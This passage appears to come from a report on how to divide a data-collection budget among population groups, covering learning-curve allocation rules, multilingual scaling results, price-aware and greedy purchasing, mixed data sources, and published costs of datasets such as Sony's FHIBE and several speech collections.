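There is also a mathematical reason to collect more examples from a scarce group rather than give its existing examples more weight. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a fixed model's average error and gives the scarce group's examples a large weight. Rolf and colleagues prove that, unless the weights already match how much the errors vary within each group, a different allocation and set of weights gives the same estimate on average with less random variation. If the scarce group's weight was too high, the better allocation takes more examples from that group and weights each one less. Because estimating one average is a survey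 problem, the best allocation has the same form as Neyman's, with population share replaced by the influence the developer wants each group to have. The proof covers only a fixed model, so it supports the experimental results but doesn't fully explain them.

### Planning from a pilot sample

The allocation rule requires error constants that nobody knows before collecting data. A developer can estimate them from a pilot sample, a small first collection used to plan the rest. The developer trains models on different-sized parts of the pilot, fits an error curve for each group, and extends the curves to the size of the full dataset.

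Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the Goodreads reviews. They began with a pilot sample of 2,500 history reviews and 2,500 fantasy reviews, fitted the curves, and chose the allocation with the lowest predicted worst-group error. They then drew 5,000 to 40,000 fresh reviews in those proportions, trained a model on them, and compared it with models trained on proportional and equal samples. They repeated the procedure with ten different pilot samples.

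On average, the method gave a lower worst-group error than either alternative at every size, and it did not raise the population's average error. But individual pilots gave widely different results, especially for the largest collection.

| New reviews | Recommended share of history reviews, lowest to highest of ten pilots | Best share in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.02% to 4% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% to 5% | 6% |
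| 20,000 | 0.005% to 14% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 0.002% to 82% | 7% |

A developer planning a collection of 40,000 reviews would have gathered about one history review based on one pilot and nearly 33,000 based on another, even though both pilots came from the same data by the same method. This is probably because the Goodreads curves are almost flat. The method chooses the allocation at which the two groups' predicted errors are equal, and with curves this flat, a tiny mistake in either one can change that allocation greatly. Extending the curves to eight times the size of the pilot magnifies the mistake.

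A real developer might do worse than the simulation, because it measured errors on a separate test set of 25,000 reviews, five times the size of the pilot. A developer with only 5,000 examples would have to set some aside for testing and would get noisier curves. Real data can also change between the pilot and the main collection.

Rolf and colleagues recommend treating the result as one signal among many. Setting a minimum for each group would also be sensible, since losses in the experiments were steepest where a group nearly disappeared. A developer could also collect the data in stages, perhaps doubling the dataset and refitting the curves each time, so that no decision depends on extending a curve very far.

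### Groups that gain little from a larger allocation

Sometimes a group's accuracy hardly depends on its allocation, so fitting a curve isn't worthwhile. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) further trained already trained models on datasets of a fixed size. They divided chest X-rays, skin images and online comments into groups in many ways, and varied each group's allocation from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points.

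Including a group's own examples in training improved accuracy for some groups but not others. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its further training included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had been trained on none from that source. A group's share of the earlier training data did not reliably predict whether more of its data would help.

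Alloula and colleagues also tried to fit the formula from the 2021 paper, but the results were unstable. When they divided the X-rays by gender, one constant was estimated at about 3,100, give or take 13,700. They suggest that the formula had worked better before because every group in the earlier experiments improved with more of its own data. They fitted straight lines instead, which show whether allocation matters but not which allocation is best. The lines were about twice as steep when fitted only to allocations below 10% or above 90%, which is consistent with the earlier finding that extreme allocations are the most harmful.

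The researchers propose that allocation matters when a model represents two groups differently internally, which a developer can measure before collecting more data. They tested this on two large radiology models, each trained on more than a million images. Balancing the further training data by type of X-ray procedure or angle of view raised accuracy by two or three percentage points, while balancing it by gender or race had little effect.

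This is a good reason not to use a whole sample budget on balancing demographic groups out of habit, but it does not show that demographic balance is unimportant in general. Alloula and colleagues divided patients only into broad pairs, such as white and non-white, and note that a finer division might give a different answer. The models had also already learned from patients of every kind, so the 0% allocation applied only to the last stage of training.

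### Tests on language models

The 2021 experiments used small models, the largest an 18-layer image network. They mostly compared two groups at a time, and every example came with a known group label. A developer with scraped photographs or anonymous recordings often has no such labels. Fitting the curves also takes much more computation when there are more groups. To fit curves for just two groups, Rolf and colleagues trained models on 124 combinations of group sizes, ten times each, for each dataset.

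Research on language models has addressed some of these limits. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (He, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) reports on more than 100 models trained on 23 languages grouped into five families. The loss for each family, a score for how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text, depended almost entirely on that family's share of the training text and fell as a power of that share. A model trained on two families therefore provided a point on each family's curve, and 15 training runs were enough to estimate all five curves.

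They then calculated the best allocation and tested it on models with 1.2 billion parameters. In the table, a loss of 1.10 means the model's loss was 10% higher than that of a model trained only on that family.

| Language family | Share of available text | Best allocation | Loss, in proportion to available text | Loss, equal sampling | Loss, best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic | 28% | 13% | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.16 |
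| Romance | 27% | 17% | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.15 |
| Slavic | 25% | 19% | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Chinese | 13% | 22% | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| Indian languages | 8% | 30% | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Average of the five | | | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.18 |

The average loss again varies little with the allocation. Moving from the proportions of the available text to the best allocation lowers it by little more than 1%, while the loss for the Indian languages falls by 13%. The best allocation here depended far more on the choice of what to average than on the exact shape of the curves. When He and colleagues added the raw losses of their smallest models, the best share for the Indian languages was only 12%. The raw loss for these languages is low, partly because of how the software splits text into fragments, so improving it does little for the total.

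The best proportions hardly changed between models with 85 million parameters and models with 1.2 billion. If this holds more widely, a developer can work out an allocation cheaply on small models and use it for a large one. Later evidence makes this less certain. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) carried out 774 training runs with models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested how well different formulas predicted the loss of models not used to fit them. On the largest models, the formula from the 2024 paper did worse than guessing their average loss every time.

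Formulas that counted only a language's own text failed in the same way. The predictions became accurate when Longpre and colleagues also counted text in other languages, with less weight. This amounts to estimating an effective sample size for each language. For Portuguese, a page of Spanish might count as a fraction of a page. Across all their tests, this change raised the share of the variation in loss that the formula explained from 70% to 98%. This result strongly supports including other groups' data in the calculation, as the 2021 formula does in a simpler way.

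They also estimated that serving four times as many languages, without making the model worse at the ones it already has, requires about 2.7 times as much text in total and a model 1.4 times as large. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, because training on one language also improves the model at others. A developer who adds languages while keeping the total amount of text fixed should therefore expect some loss of accuracy, though less than if training on one language didn't help with the others.

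Even a model with 8 billion parameters is small compared with the leading chatbots, and gaps between groups may not shrink as models grow. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which larger models, trained on the same amount of data, had wider gaps in performance between some varieties of English. Developers who use small models to plan an allocation should therefore hold back part of the budget until they have tested the full-sized model on each group.

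## Dividing a budget when some groups cost more to reach

Recruiting a speaker in a remote village usually costs more than recruiting one in the capital. Developers with a fixed amount of money therefore get fewer examples in total if they spend more of it on groups that are expensive to reach.

### Adding price to the allocation rule

The equal-price rule came from making the gain from one more example, γpσ²/m^(p+1), equal across groups, where γ is a group's population share and σ² its error constant. When prices differ, the developer has to equalise the gain per dollar instead, which is that amount divided by *c*, the price of an example. This gives a new rule:

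number of examples is proportional to (γσ²/c)^(1/(p+1))

The developer then scales all the numbers up or down until the total cost equals the budget. Rolf and colleagues derive only the rule for equal prices, but the version for unequal prices follows from their formula under the strong assumption that examples from one group do not help the others.

When *p* = 1, the exponent is 1/2, so a group that costs four times as much per example gets half as many examples as an otherwise identical group, but twice the money. When *p* = 0.5, the expensive group gets 40% as many examples and 1.6 times the money, and when *p* = 0.2, it gets 31% as many and 1.3 times the money. The flatter the learning curves, the closer the developer should come to spending the same on both groups.

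The case for over-sampling a small group weakens when its examples cost more than other groups' examples. With equal prices and error constants, a group with 10% of the population should get more than 10% of the examples. Its share should fall as its examples become more expensive, and the price at which it reaches exactly 10% depends heavily on *p*. That price is nine times the majority's when *p* = 1, three times when *p* = 0.5, and only about 1.6 times when *p* = 0.2. Most of the estimates of *p* in Rolf and colleagues' experiments were around 0.2 or lower, so a fairly small price difference could remove the case for over-sampling, at least for a developer who cares only about the average.

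In the accent example, suppose that a northern recording costs $1, a southern one costs $4, and the budget is $10,000.

| Allocation | Northern recordings | Southern recordings | Northern error | Southern error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampling | 6,923 | 769 | 3.6% | 21.6% | 5.4% |
| Equal sampling | 2,000 | 2,000 | 6.7% | 13.4% | 7.4% |
| Enough data for equal accuracy | 588 | 2,353 | 12.4% | 12.4% | 12.4% |
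| Best proportions at equal prices | 4,052 | 1,487 | 4.7% | 15.6% | 5.8% |
| Best allocation at these prices | 6,319 | 920 | 3.8% | 19.8% | 5.4% |

The best allocation is now barely better than proportional sampling, with an average error of 5.37% compared with 5.41%. It leaves southerners with an error rate of 19.8%, more than five times that of northerners. Equal accuracy is now very expensive, because the developer still needs four southern recordings for every northern one, and they now cost $16. The rule only finds the lowest average error for the money, so a developer who thinks the southern error rate is unacceptable has to give southerners' errors more weight than their population share.

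If examples do help other groups, a developer who follows the rule buys too many expensive ones. Part of the error shrinks as the whole dataset grows, and the size of the dataset now depends on which examples the developer buys, so this part can no longer be left out of the calculation. Every example reduces it equally, whichever group it comes from, so cheap examples reduce it more per dollar.

This carry-over between groups, also called spillover, can work in only one direction. In Rolf and colleagues' skin images, pictures of older patients improved the model's results on younger patients, but the reverse effect was small. Alloula and colleagues found that the model's accuracy on some groups hardly depended on those groups' share of the data, so paying extra for examples from them would be a waste. A developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how much each group's data helps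 the others.

### A four-country example

Cai and colleagues include both prices and carry-over in their example of a model that detects deforestation. A developer has a budget of 1,000 to label satellite images from four countries. Labeling an image from country 3 costs 2, and labeling one from any other country costs 1.

A country's score is the square root of the number of useful images the model has for it. An image from the country itself counts as one useful image, except in country 2, where it counts as half. An image from any other country counts as 0.3. For example, with 200 images from each country, country 1 has 200 + 0.3 × 600 = 380 useful images and a score of 19.5.

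| Plan | Images from countries 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Scores of countries 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 19.5, 16.7, 19.5, 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Proportional to land area | 222, 222, 222, 111 | 19.7, 16.7, 19.7, 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Parity (equal scores) | 133, 467, 133, 133 | 18.8, 18.8, 18.8, 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Highest average score | 500, 0, 0, 500 | 25.5, 17.3, 17.3, 25.5 | 21.4 |

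The plan with the highest average score buys no images from country 2 or 3. Once the developer has 500 images from each of countries 1 and 4, another image from country 2 is cheap but would raise the total score about 19% less than another image from country 1. An image from country 3 would raise it about 15% more, but costs twice as much. Country 3's images would be worth buying if they cost less than about 1.15.

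The parity plan spends almost half the budget on country 2, because that country needs the most images to catch up. It raises country 2's score to 18.8, but the other three countries do worse than under equal sampling.

The best plan can leave a country out completely only because of carry-over. If images from one country did not help the others, the best plan would be to buy 333, 167, 83 and 333 images, because a country with no images would score zero and its first few images would be very valuable.

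### Leaving countries out of the data

One objection to this plan is that it abandons two countries, one only because its images are expensive. High prices often result from poor roads, a shortage of trained workers or past neglect, so a developer who always avoids expensive data may keep passing over the same people. Alloula and colleagues warn that research on when a group's share of the training data matters could be misused to justify not investing in data on marginalised groups.

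Cai and colleagues first answer that the two countries still do reasonably well. Country 2 even scores higher with no images of its own than under equal sampling, because the developer can afford 1,000 images in total instead of 800. Country 3 scores lower, at 17.3 instead of 19.5.

They also let the developer give some countries more weight. If country 4 counts one and a half times as much as each of the others, the best plan becomes 143 images from country 1 and 857 from country 4, which raises country 4's score to 30.0. Country 3, however, would have to count more than four times as much as each other country in this example before the developer should buy any images from it.

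The developer could also give more weight to improvements where scores are low. Cai and colleagues suggest doing this with a concave utility function, such as the sum of the logarithms of the scores. In this example, the best plan is still 500 images from each of countries 1 and 4, because country 1's images also help countries 2 and 3 and remain the better purchase at these prices.

A simpler remedy is to set a minimum. If the developer must buy at least 100 images from country 3 and divides the rest of the money between countries 1 and 4, country 3's score rises from 17.3 to 18.4 and the average falls from 21.4 to 20.4. Country 2's score also falls, from 17.3 to 16.4, because the developer can now afford only 900 images.

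A minimum also protects against mistakes about carry-over. Suppose images from other countries really count as 0.1 instead of 0.3. Countries 2 and 3 would then each score 10.0 under the plan that leaves them out, while equal sampling would give them 12.6 and 16.1. A developer with no images from country 3 might not notice, since testing the model there also requires labelled images.

Cai and colleagues suggest that outsiders could use the same calculation to audit a dataset. An auditor chooses the weights that seem right, calculates the best possible result for the developer's budget, and compares it with the result of the developer's actual allocation. A large gap suggests that the developer's priorities differed from the auditor's.

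Requiring balanced data could also change the budget itself. *The Cost of Balanced Training-Data Production in an Online Data Market* (Chaintreau, Maio and Ziani, 2025) analyses a theoretical market in which companies choose how much data to produce about each group, depending on what it costs and what it will earn. For example, a word of text might cost $0.001 to produce in a common language and $0.003 in a rare one. In a small market, requiring balance can make production unprofitable, so companies leave and even the groups the requirement was meant to help end up with less data. In a large and growing market, the cost of balancing can shrink to a negligible fraction of the total value. The model assumes that data about one group does not help with another, which probably makes balance look more expensive than it is.

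### Buying data in small steps

The discussion so far assumes that the developer knows every learning curve in advance. *Slice Tuner* (2020) describes a system that estimates the curves and updates them as new data arrives. In tests on real datasets, the system produced more accurate and fairer models than simpler methods with the same budget, even when the estimated curves were unreliable.

Cai and colleagues propose a greedy algorithm, meaning one that always takes the best next step without planning further ahead. It needs only the current slope of each curve:

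1. Choose a small amount of money to spend at each step.
2. For each group, estimate how much the weighted total of the groups' scores would rise if the whole amount went on examples from that group.
3. Buy from the group with the largest estimated rise.
4. Retrain the model, measure the scores again and update the estimates.
5. Repeat until the money runs out.

The second step accounts for price, because the same amount of money buys fewer examples from an expensive group. The algorithm differs from always buying data for the group with the worst current score. That approach doesn't account for how quickly the group improves, so it can spend heavily on a group whose score barely changes.

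Cai and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm finds the best plan if its estimates are accurate, the curves keep rising but get flatter, and buying from one group doesn't change the value of buying from another. Each batch from a group is then worth less than the one before. The greedy algorithm makes the same purchases the developer would make by ranking every possible batch by its value and buying from the top of the list until the money ran out.

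Carry-over usually breaks the last condition, but the algorithm still found the best plan in the four-country example. It also came very close to the best plan in random tests with two to ten groups and varied prices, weights and carry-over, as long as the steps were small. All these tests used curves that flatten steadily. If a model learns nothing about a language until it has seen several thousand sentences, the first small batch will bring no improvement, so the algorithm may never buy a second.

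For a more realistic test, Cai and colleagues simulated polygenic risk scores, which estimate a person's risk of a disease from many genetic variants. They simulated the genomes of 200,000 people of European ancestry and 200,000 of African ancestry, and assigned a disease to 5% of each group. A preventive treatment cost 5 units and was worth 100 to anyone who would otherwise fall ill, so the policy was to treat people whose estimated risk was above 5%. Each group's score was the policy's average value per person. Treating everybody would score zero, and perfect predictions would score 4.75.

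The developer began with 500 samples from each group and bought more in steps of 100, up to a total of 5,000. The program estimated each slope by fitting a straight line to the last five measurements. It then varied each estimate randomly, by more when the estimate was less certain, so that one unlucky measurement would not rule out a group.

The African-ancestry model scored 1.69 with 500 samples and 2.31 with 5,000. The European-ancestry model went from 0.16 to 0.45. The African-ancestry model scored higher because the researchers set up the disease using variants more common in the African-ancestry population. In practice, risk scores have often worked less well for people of African descent, who make up about 2% of participants in the underlying genetic studies, compared with 78% for people of European descent.

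Always buying for the group with the lower score meant buying only European samples, which left the African-ancestry group with a much lower score and barely raised the other group's. Cai and colleagues also ran the greedy algorithm with each group's score weighted by its share of the US population. This version bought more African-ancestry samples than proportional sampling did and achieved a higher average score. It came close to the best possible result for a wide range of weights.

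The simulation is good evidence that the algorithm works with noisy estimates. It did not test unequal prices, because every sample cost the same, or carry-over between groups, because each group had a separate model. Retraining after each purchase would be impractical for a large model, so its developer could instead buy a few large batches or train smaller models to estimate the slopes.

### Sources that contain a mixture of groups

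Developers often can't buy examples from one group at a time. A clinic, a phone company or a recruitment website supplies data on whoever uses it, and the developer may not learn which group a person belongs to until after paying for their data. *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources* (Harding, Singh and Kandasamy, 2026) works out how to divide a budget among such sources.

In the paper's main example, researchers have $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index of adults in a state where 25% are physically active and 75% are inactive. An urban clinic charges $1 per person, but 80% of its patients are active. A rural clinic charges $2 per person, and its patients have the same mix of active and inactive people as the state. The researchers learn whether someone is active only after measuring them, from a questionnaire.

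To compare plans, Harding and colleagues calculate an effective sample size, which is the number of people measured divided by a penalty for mismatch. To get the penalty, they square each group's share of the population, divide by its share of the sample, and add up the results. The penalty is 1 for a perfectly matched sample and higher for any other. For the urban clinic, the penalty is 0.25²/0.8 + 0.75²/0.2, or about 2.89, so its 1,000 patients are worth about 346 people from a perfectly matched sample.

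| Plan | People measured | Active | Inactive | Penalty | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban clinic only | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 2.89 | 346 |
| Rural clinic only | 500 | 125 | 375 | 1.00 | 500 |
| Best mixture: 152 urban, 424 rural | 576 | 228 | 348 | 1.09 | 529 |

The best plan does not match the population, even though a perfectly matched source is available. In the matched sample of 500, one more active person would improve the estimate exactly as much as one more inactive person, so two urban patients are better than one rural patient, who costs the same as both together. As the researchers move money to the urban clinic, adding an active person helps less and adding an inactive person helps more. At the best mixture, one more inactive person improves the estimate nearly four times as much as one more active person. One rural patient then helps as much as two urban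 patients, so moving more money would not improve the estimate.

Going from 500 to 529 reduces the typical error of the estimate by less than 3%. The gain is small because the urban clinic is only half the price and most of its patients come from the group the researchers need less. If the urban clinic charged 50 cents per patient, the researchers should spend the whole budget there. Its 2,000 patients would give as precise an estimate as 692 matched ones, 38% more than the rural clinic could supply.

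The researchers must reweight a mismatched sample to benefit from it. They average active and inactive people separately, then combine the two averages using the state's proportions, 25% active and 75% inactive. If active people averaged 24 and inactive people 29, the true state average would be 27.75. The plain average of the 576 people would be about 27.0 because 40% of them are active, and measuring more people in the same proportions would not correct the error.

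Reweighting works only if active people at the urban clinic are like active people at the rural one, and the same holds for inactive people. Harding and colleagues assume this, which they consider reasonable when the groups are defined in enough detail. For training data, the assumption will often be false. A 30-year-old woman recruited through a technology website may type different questions from a woman of the same age recruited at a market. In that case, the formula underestimates the value of a matched source.

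The researchers also need to know the mix of people at each source. According to Harding and colleagues, an error of 1% in these proportions could make the expected squared error about 6% larger in the worst case, which would cancel the gain from the best mixture in the example. For a gain this small, a developer might sensibly avoid the complication and use the matched clinic alone.

Training a model is harder than estimating an average, but Harding and colleagues show that effective sample size matters for both. They prove an upper limit on the error of a reweighted model and, for sorting things into two classes, a lower limit that no method can beat. Both limits fall roughly with the square root of the effective sample size. The gap between them grows with the number of groups and is larger when one group is very small, so the plan with the largest effective sample size is not necessarily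 the best one for training.

They tested the method in simulations with two sets of sources, one with 10 sources and 5 groups and another with 20 sources and 20 groups. They compared it with four simpler plans:

- buying the same number of examples from every source
- buying more from cheaper sources
- matching the target population as closely as possible
- matching the population and then shifting towards cheaper sources

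The researchers tested budgets from $25 to $500, repeating each test 100 times, and their method did best. When sorting examples into two classes with a $500 budget, it made about 2 more mistakes per 100 than the best possible model of its kind. Taking equal numbers from every source led to more than 20 extra mistakes per 100, and so did close matching.

Such a large advantage is probably unusual. Harding and colleagues designed the first set of sources to suit their method, with prices from $0.02 to $4 per example and some cheap sources that covered only a few groups. The second set was meant to be more realistic, with prices from $0.10 to $1. In both sets, people in a given group were alike whichever source they came from, so reweighting worked as well as it could.

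Once a developer has decided how many examples each group needs, the problem becomes filling those quotas as cheaply as possible. Nargesian, Asudeh and Jagadish, in *Tailoring Data Source Distributions for Fairness-aware Data Integration*, study how to combine sources to do this. Shahbazi and colleagues describe the approach as choosing the next source by its cost and its chance of supplying someone from a scarce group. In the clinic example, finding one inactive person costs $5 on average at the urban clinic and $2.67 at the rural one, even though the urban clinic charges half as much per patient.

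### Farm surveys and satellite maps in Togo

For data about places, much of the cost is travel. Togo's Ministry of Agriculture surveys about 2,000 households a year. It wants to train a model on the answers to map farming across the country from satellite images, and it has a small budget for extra households. In *Mapping on a Budget*, Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025) ask where to survey the extra households. The survey visits households in clusters to save on travel, so large areas have no surveyed households. Going to a new region means longer journeys and training new interviewers.

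Buying data in small steps doesn't suit this kind of survey, because the ministry has to plan all the visits before anyone sets out. Betti and colleagues therefore use a utility function that estimates how good a set of locations will be before anyone has collected data there:

utility = −λ × (sum over groups of γ/√m) − (1 − λ)/√n

Here γ is a group's share of the target area, *m* is its number of examples and *n* is the total number. The function simplifies Rolf and colleagues' formula by setting *p* and *q* to 0.5 and using the same constants for every group. The first part favours spreading the data across groups, even when some are expensive to reach, and the second favours buying as many examples as possible. Betti and colleagues gave the two parts equal weight by setting λ to 0.5. A program then finds the set of locations with the highest utility within the budget.

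They tried defining groups by administrative region and by the appearance of the satellite images, which a program sorted into clusters of similar scenes. To check whether the function could predict which datasets would be useful, they trained models of US population density on many samples. The correlation between the ranking by utility and the ranking by accuracy was 0.51 with image groups, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.35 with states as groups, slightly worse than the 0.38 they got by counting examples.

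The farm survey covers too few places to check a map of the whole country, so the test used 23,683 measurements of soil acidity in Togo instead. Each simulation began with 500 measurements from two of Togo's five regions, and measurements in the other regions cost more. The table gives R², the fraction of the variation in acidity that the model explained, averaged over ten runs. The average was 0.09 before the developer bought any extra data.

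| Extra budget | More clusters in the same regions | As many clusters as possible | Random clusters anywhere | Utility with administrative groups | Utility with image groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Image groups gave the best or joint best average at every budget. Spending 100 with image groups gave better results than spending 1,000 on more clusters in the regions already covered. Buying as many clusters as possible was the worst plan overall, and with small budgets it did no better than buying nothing. But even the best models explained less than a quarter of the variation, and differences between plans were often within the variation from run to run.

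Betti and colleagues ran similar tests on household consumption in India and on population density and tree cover in the United States. Including Togo, they compared plans at 16 combinations of task and budget. One of the utility-based plans had the best average in 13 of them and tied for best in another. This count somewhat overstates the method's performance, because the best way to define groups varied and a developer would have to choose one beforehand. Random clusters did better in India at a budget of 1,000, with an R² of 0.26 against 0.19 for the better utility-based plan.

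Choosing clusters at random from the whole country, without considering cost, was often nearly as good as the optimised plans. Most of the benefit seems to come from spreading the data out, so a developer without the time or skill to optimise could still get much of that benefit.

In another test on the Togo soil data, Betti and colleagues kept the cost of a cluster at 25 in the regions already covered and raised it from 25 to 50 elsewhere to reflect higher travel costs. Every plan improved the model less as the price rose, because the same budget bought less data, but image groups still gave the best average. Betti and colleagues recommend image groups for the ministry's next survey but warn that farm surveys measure different things from soil acidity. They advise checking the method on more closely related data first, if any exists, and reviewing the proposed locations with the ministry.

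## What targeted collection costs in practice

The allocation rules assume that the price of an example is known. In practice, a developer has to calculate it from several costs, and the payment to the person in the photograph or recording is often one of the smaller ones.

### The parts of the price

A developer who collects data from people pays for seven things:

- finding people who belong to the right groups
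- paying them for their time
- equipment and travel
- annotation, which means adding the labels or transcripts that a model learns from
- quality checks
- consent forms and legal work
- data that fails the checks, which the developer has usually already paid for

Some of these costs are fixed per person or per project. Finding a speaker costs the same whether she records for ten minutes or ten hours, so recording fewer speakers for longer lowers the cost per hour of speech but makes the data less varied. A lawyer needs about as long to write a consent form for 1,000 images as for 100,000, so small projects pay more per example.

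Rejected examples raise the cost of each usable one. If each example costs *c* and a fraction *v* passes the checks, each usable example costs *c*/*v*. If southern recordings cost $4 each and half fail, each usable recording costs $8.

Checking audio quality early reduces the time wasted on unusable recordings. *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Project Vaani, which records speech across India, had people describe a few sample images before registering them. Only those whose recordings were good enough went on to record up to 15 minutes, so an echoing room or a bad phone wasted only a short test.

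### Finding people from small groups

Suppose it costs *k* to contact one person and ask whether they belong to a group, and the group makes up a fraction *s* of the people contacted. The developer needs 1/*s* contacts on average to find one member, so each member costs an average of *k*/*s* to find. At $1 a contact and a 2% share, that is $50 before paying for any data.

Finding people who belong to two groups at once costs far more. If a tenth of the group's members are over 65, finding one of them costs $500. However, a single search can serve several groups. To find 100 people from each of three groups with shares of 2%, 10% and 30%, the developer needs about 5,000 contacts for the smallest group, and those contacts will include more than enough members of the other two.

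The developer can raise *s* by searching where more people speak the language. In a district where 40% of people speak it, a contact might cost $5 because of travel, but each speaker found would cost only $12.50. But people in that district may not talk like speakers who have moved to the capital.

Many of the people who are found never finish. If a fraction *r* of them finish, the cost per finisher is *k*/(*sr*). *Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (2026) describes a speech collection in Peru for which 396 volunteers registered, 151 contributed and 31 completed the full campaign. If each registration had cost $1, each contributor would have cost $2.62 and each finisher $12.77. Paid recruits would probably drop out less often.

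Some projects pay local recruiters by result. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a paper on collecting speech in Kenya, reports that coordinators for languages such as Maasai and Somali received 700 shillings, about $5.40, for each person who joined and completed an hour of usable recordings. Screening strangers at $1 per contact would match that price only if nearly one in five belonged to the target group and completed the recordings. A good coordinator already knows whom to ask, but the people one coordinator knows may be similar to one another.

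### Sony's FHIBE photographs

One of the most detailed public budgets is for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a set of photographs from Sony AI. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people in 81 countries and areas. Developers use the set to test whether computer-vision models work equally well for different people. Its terms forbid ordinary training, but collecting similar images for training would take most of the same work.

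Sony bought the photographs through vendors, companies that recruit and pay people on a client's behalf. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that Sony assessed ten vendors, tried six and chose four. People uploaded pictures of themselves, including old ones, and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. Other workers marked 33 points on each body and outlined features such as hair, arms and clothing. In all, 296 annotators and 184 quality checkers took part.

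Three vendors supplied 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Sony kept 36% of them.

| Cost | Total | Per released image |
|---|---|---|
| Images from vendors | $308,500 | $29.90 |
| Quality checks, legal services and data platform | $450,000 | $43.61 |
| Total without staff | $758,500 | $73.51 |

The largest share of rejected images, 6,868, had poor quality or did not meet the specifications. Another 5,855 had problems with their consent or copyright forms. Sony removed 3,848 more because it suspected that the person who sent the picture was not the person in it. That leaves about 1,800 rejected images, some of which probably came from groups that already had enough, since the team removed images from those groups at random.

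Fraud is a particular risk when a developer seeks images of scarce groups. Vendors offered more money for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave impostors a reason to submit other people's photographs. Older people and people with lighter skin appeared more often in the suspicious images than in the rest. Xiang and colleagues cannot tell why people cheated, but the higher payments are a plausible reason. If so, images of scarce groups are expensive to collect both because each one costs more and because fewer pass checks.

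Despite the spending, Sony did not get the balance it planned. It had asked for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but older people remained underrepresented. About 45% of the images came from Africa and 4% from Europe. All the instructions were in English and participants had to pass a short English test, so the dataset also leaves out many people who know little English, a group the quotas did not cover.

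The total excludes the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on FHIBE at least part-time over two to three years. If they spent a tenth of their time on it for two and a half years, at $150,000 per full-time year, their work would cost about $940,000. That is more than all the other costs combined, and would bring the total to about $164 per released image.

A larger collection would lower some of these costs per image. If Sony had released ten times as many images and the $450,000 had stayed the same, that part of the cost would have fallen from $44 to about $4 an image. But the $450,000 includes quality checks, which take longer when there are more images, so the real saving would be smaller.

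Photographs of objects can be much cheaper to collect. Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid $1.08 an image, also excluding researchers' time, for the 61,940 photographs in *GeoDE*, which show things such as stoves and bags. Vendor payments per released FHIBE image were about 28 times as high. Photographs of objects don't require a subject's consent or labels for age and ancestry. GeoDE's workers also had to name only the object in each picture, while FHIBE's annotators traced the parts of a body.

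### What an hour of speech costs

Few projects publish their costs. Of the 27 image datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE, only one provided any information about its costs. Speech projects usually report how many hours of audio they collected, but readers often have to estimate the cost from grants and rates of pay.

The cheapest examples rely on volunteers. *Methods to Increase the Amount of Data for Speech Recognition* (2025) describes two events at Armenian universities where people read sentences aloud in return for certificates and merchandise. The events produced 48 hours of speech for about $1,000. A later online collection using texts from a magazine added 69 hours for about $150.

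AfriVoices-KE paid speakers $16 for each usable hour, transcribers $38 an hour and reviewers $27 an hour. The three payments total $81 for each hour of speech if the last two rates refer to hours of audio, and much more if they refer to hours of work.

African Next Voices recorded speech in 18 languages in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports that it produced 9,000 hours with support from a $2.2 million Gates Foundation grant. The grant comes to $244 an hour. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which describes a Meta speech recogniser, reports that Meta also supported the project, so the full cost was probably higher.

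| Collection | Hours | Money reported | Cost per hour | Some costs left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian, online | 69 | About $150 | $2 | A month of engineering |
| Armenian, university events | 48 | About $1,000 | $21 | A month of a manager's time |
| AfriVoices-KE | – | Rates of pay | $81 or more | Recruiters, travel, project staff |
| African Next Voices | 9,000 | $2.2 million | $244 | Money from other funders |

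The hundredfold range is partly due to the Armenian figures leaving out staff time. If a month of staff time costs $2,000, they rise to about $31 and $63 an hour. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from differences in the work. University students can read aloud from a screen with little help, while a farmer describing his crops needs a recruiter, perhaps a borrowed phone, and someone to transcribe what he said.

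The two largest collections are harder to price because their total budgets do not appear to be public. Project Vaani, which Google funds, according to Kernel's *Our Languages, Our Data*, has released about 31,270 hours of speech from 158,441 speakers in 165 Indian districts. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of more than 14,100 hours in 27 African languages. Five African organisations led the work between 2021 and 2024, with technical support from Google. The WAXAL partners paid transcribers well above the local average. They rejected only 5.1% of the raw audio, which would add about 5% to the price of a usable hour, whereas Sony's rejections almost tripled the price of an image.

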